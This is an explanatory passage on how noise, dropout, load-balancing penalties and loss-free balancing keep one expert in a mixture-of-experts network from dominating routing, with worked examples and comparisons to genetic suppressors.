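Suppose one expert scores 2 and another 1.5, and the noise added to each score has a standard deviation of 0.5. The second expert wins about 24 per cent of the time. If the gap between their scores grows to 3, it wins about once in 90,000 times. Noise of a fixed size can therefore keep a small lead from growing, but it does little to help an expert that is already far behind.

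The result is similar in Kiselev's model, where a higher temperature T makes the choices more random. With a at 3 and γ at 1, equal use becomes stable once T reaches 1.5. In this simple case, randomization suppresses a part's self-reinforcing advantage by giving its rival more chances to train. Dropout works differently, by changing which partners a neuron trains with.

Load balancing instead responds to the imbalance itself. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives the standard penalty, which engineers add to the task loss after multiplying it by a constant λ:

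n · Σ fᵢPᵢ

where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. With four equally used experts, the penalty is 1. If one has 70 per cent of both the tokens and the probability, and the others have 10 per cent each, it rises to 2.08. The penalty pushes the router's probabilities down most strongly for the busiest experts.

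A newer method, loss-free balancing, works without changing the loss, by adding an adjustable number to each expert's score before the router chooses. The number gradually falls for experts that receive more tokens than average and rises for those that receive fewer.

Both methods are more like a suppressor than like meiosis, because they counteract an advantage after it has appeared. Unlike fair segregation, they equalize how much each expert handles, so under strict balancing even the best expert could never handle much more than its share. Dropout's penalty on large contributions would hold back the best part in a similar way.

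According to *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (2026), the gradients from a balancing penalty can conflict with the task's gradients, which may slow training or limit the network's final quality. Kiselev's results suggest that a very weak penalty may not work. In a small network that chose one of two experts for each input, low values of the penalty weight λ barely changed the imbalance. Above a threshold, both the imbalance and the error fell substantially.

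Engineers also balance experts to spread work evenly over the hardware, a reason unrelated to selfishness. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), the same penalty has to do this and keep experts from falling out of use. These aims can conflict, because a model may work best when it uses some experts more than others, while the hardware runs best with equal loads.

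Unequal use alone therefore does not show that a part is harmful. *Least-Loaded Expert Parallelism* (2026) reports that even leading models use their experts somewhat unequally, though much less so than when a few experts take over. It treats mild imbalance as natural in a well-trained model and warns that forcing equal use could disrupt useful specialisation. To tell a useful specialist from an expert that is used more only because it had an early lead, researchers would have to give the neglected experts more training and see whether the whole network improved.
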